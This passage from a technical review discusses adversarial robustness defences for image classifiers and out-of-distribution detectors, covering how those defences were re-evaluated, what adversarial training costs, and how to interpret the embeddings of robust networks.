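The stability loss used by Mirzaei and Mathis also calls for caution. It comes from Kang (2021), *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, which used it to make a classifier robust. When Croce and colleagues re-tested that classifier, its robust accuracy fell from the reported 57.8% to 52.2%, below the 53.9% that the underlying TRADES network reached without the stability layer.

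They attacked the full system with adversarial images built against the TRADES network alone, without the added layer. The original evaluation had included a similar test with AutoAttack, but AutoAttack returns the unaltered image whenever it fails, so most of the transferred images weren't adversarial.

Mirzaei and Mathis ran PGD through their whole system for 1,000 steps with ten random starts, which is a serious test. But a layer that shrinks displacements also shrinks the gradients the attacker needs. Attacks built on the encoder alone would therefore be a valuable further test, especially since nearly all the improvement comes from the stability terms.

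### Later attempts

*HALO* extends the TRADES idea to detection. It trains on attacked versions of both familiar images and a separate collection of outliers. Its average AUROC was 3 points higher than that of the next best method tested without an attack, and 7 points higher with one.

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) trains a network on attacked images, without needing outlier images, and projects the embeddings onto two curved surfaces. One is a sphere on which every embedding has length 1, so the network can't reduce distances by shrinking everything. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC was about 7 points higher than that of an earlier robust method. However, that figure averages results from five attacks and a test with no attack, whereas a real attacker would choose the attack that works best.

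Retraining may not be necessary. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) add random noise to several copies of an image, calculate an existing detector's score for each copy and take the median. They also measure how much the scores vary, because unfamiliar images tend to give less stable scores. They give a confident score more weight if it is stable. Under attack, the method's AUROC was up to 40 points higher than earlier detectors'. They argue that the method resists gradient attacks because it uses no gradients, but that doesn't follow, since an attacker can still compute gradients of the underlying score.

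Large general-purpose encoders haven't removed the problem. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests a defence for detectors that spot defects in photographs of manufactured goods. A fully adaptive attacker at 8/255 reduced the defended detector's AUROC to 0.67, 0.63 and 0.55 on three datasets.

### What the training costs

Joe and colleagues' network classified 84% of benign CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 98% for their ordinary network. The loss can be smaller, since the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers now correctly classify about 94% of benign images. Without an attack, Mirzaei and Mathis's out-of-distribution detector had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.93 for the best ordinary detector. Under attack, their detector fell to 0.74 and the ordinary one to 0.02.

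Training also takes much longer. Each PGD step needs about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so ten-step adversarial training needs roughly eleven times as much as ordinary training. Joe and colleagues used 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. Some methods also slow down the finished system. Kang's stability layer doubled the time per image, and noise-based smoothing runs the network once for every noisy copy.

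Defences are still weakest against unfamiliar kinds of change. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. On the attacks that hurt them most, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average results had improved. The adversarial cluster reduced this problem on CIFAR-10 but was far from solving it.

### Reading the embeddings of such a network

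Researchers often interpret an embedding by looking at its nearest neighbours or by training a simple classifier to read properties from it. In an ordinary network, an altered truck image can have an embedding surrounded by those of automobiles. A researcher looking at those neighbours would wrongly conclude that the picture shows an automobile, although the embedding is still a good guide to the network's answer.

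Training for separation makes adversarial embeddings detectable, at least for attacks like those used in training. But it also pulls successful adversarial examples of every class towards the same point, so a flagged embedding may reveal little about what the image shows. Adversarial images can also go unflagged. For 40% of the CIFAR-10 images that Joe and colleagues' network initially handled correctly, PGD found a version within 0.03 that the network misclassified and accepted as normal.

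Training a network for stability makes small changes to an image less likely to overturn an interpretation of its embedding. A stable label doesn't guarantee a stable interpretation, because the interpretation may depend on directions that the classifier ignores. Testing its stability requires attacking the interpretation itself. Standard adversarial training may also remove detail within each class, because it encourages the embeddings of that class to collapse together. TRADES leaves more variation in the embeddings, but nobody has shown that this variation is meaningful.

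Robust networks often look easier to interpret, in that the images they confidently assign to a class can resemble real members of it, like the recognisable deer that Salvatore and colleagues sampled. However, appearance is not a reliable test of robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) examined a classifier that its designers had taken to be robust. Attacks on it produced noise that visibly resembled the target class, yet adaptive attacks reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

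An ordinary classifier may not use the clear, stable features that a researcher finds in an adversarially trained one. Someone who wants to understand a deployed network therefore has to examine that network's own embeddings, even if a robust version would be easier to interpret.
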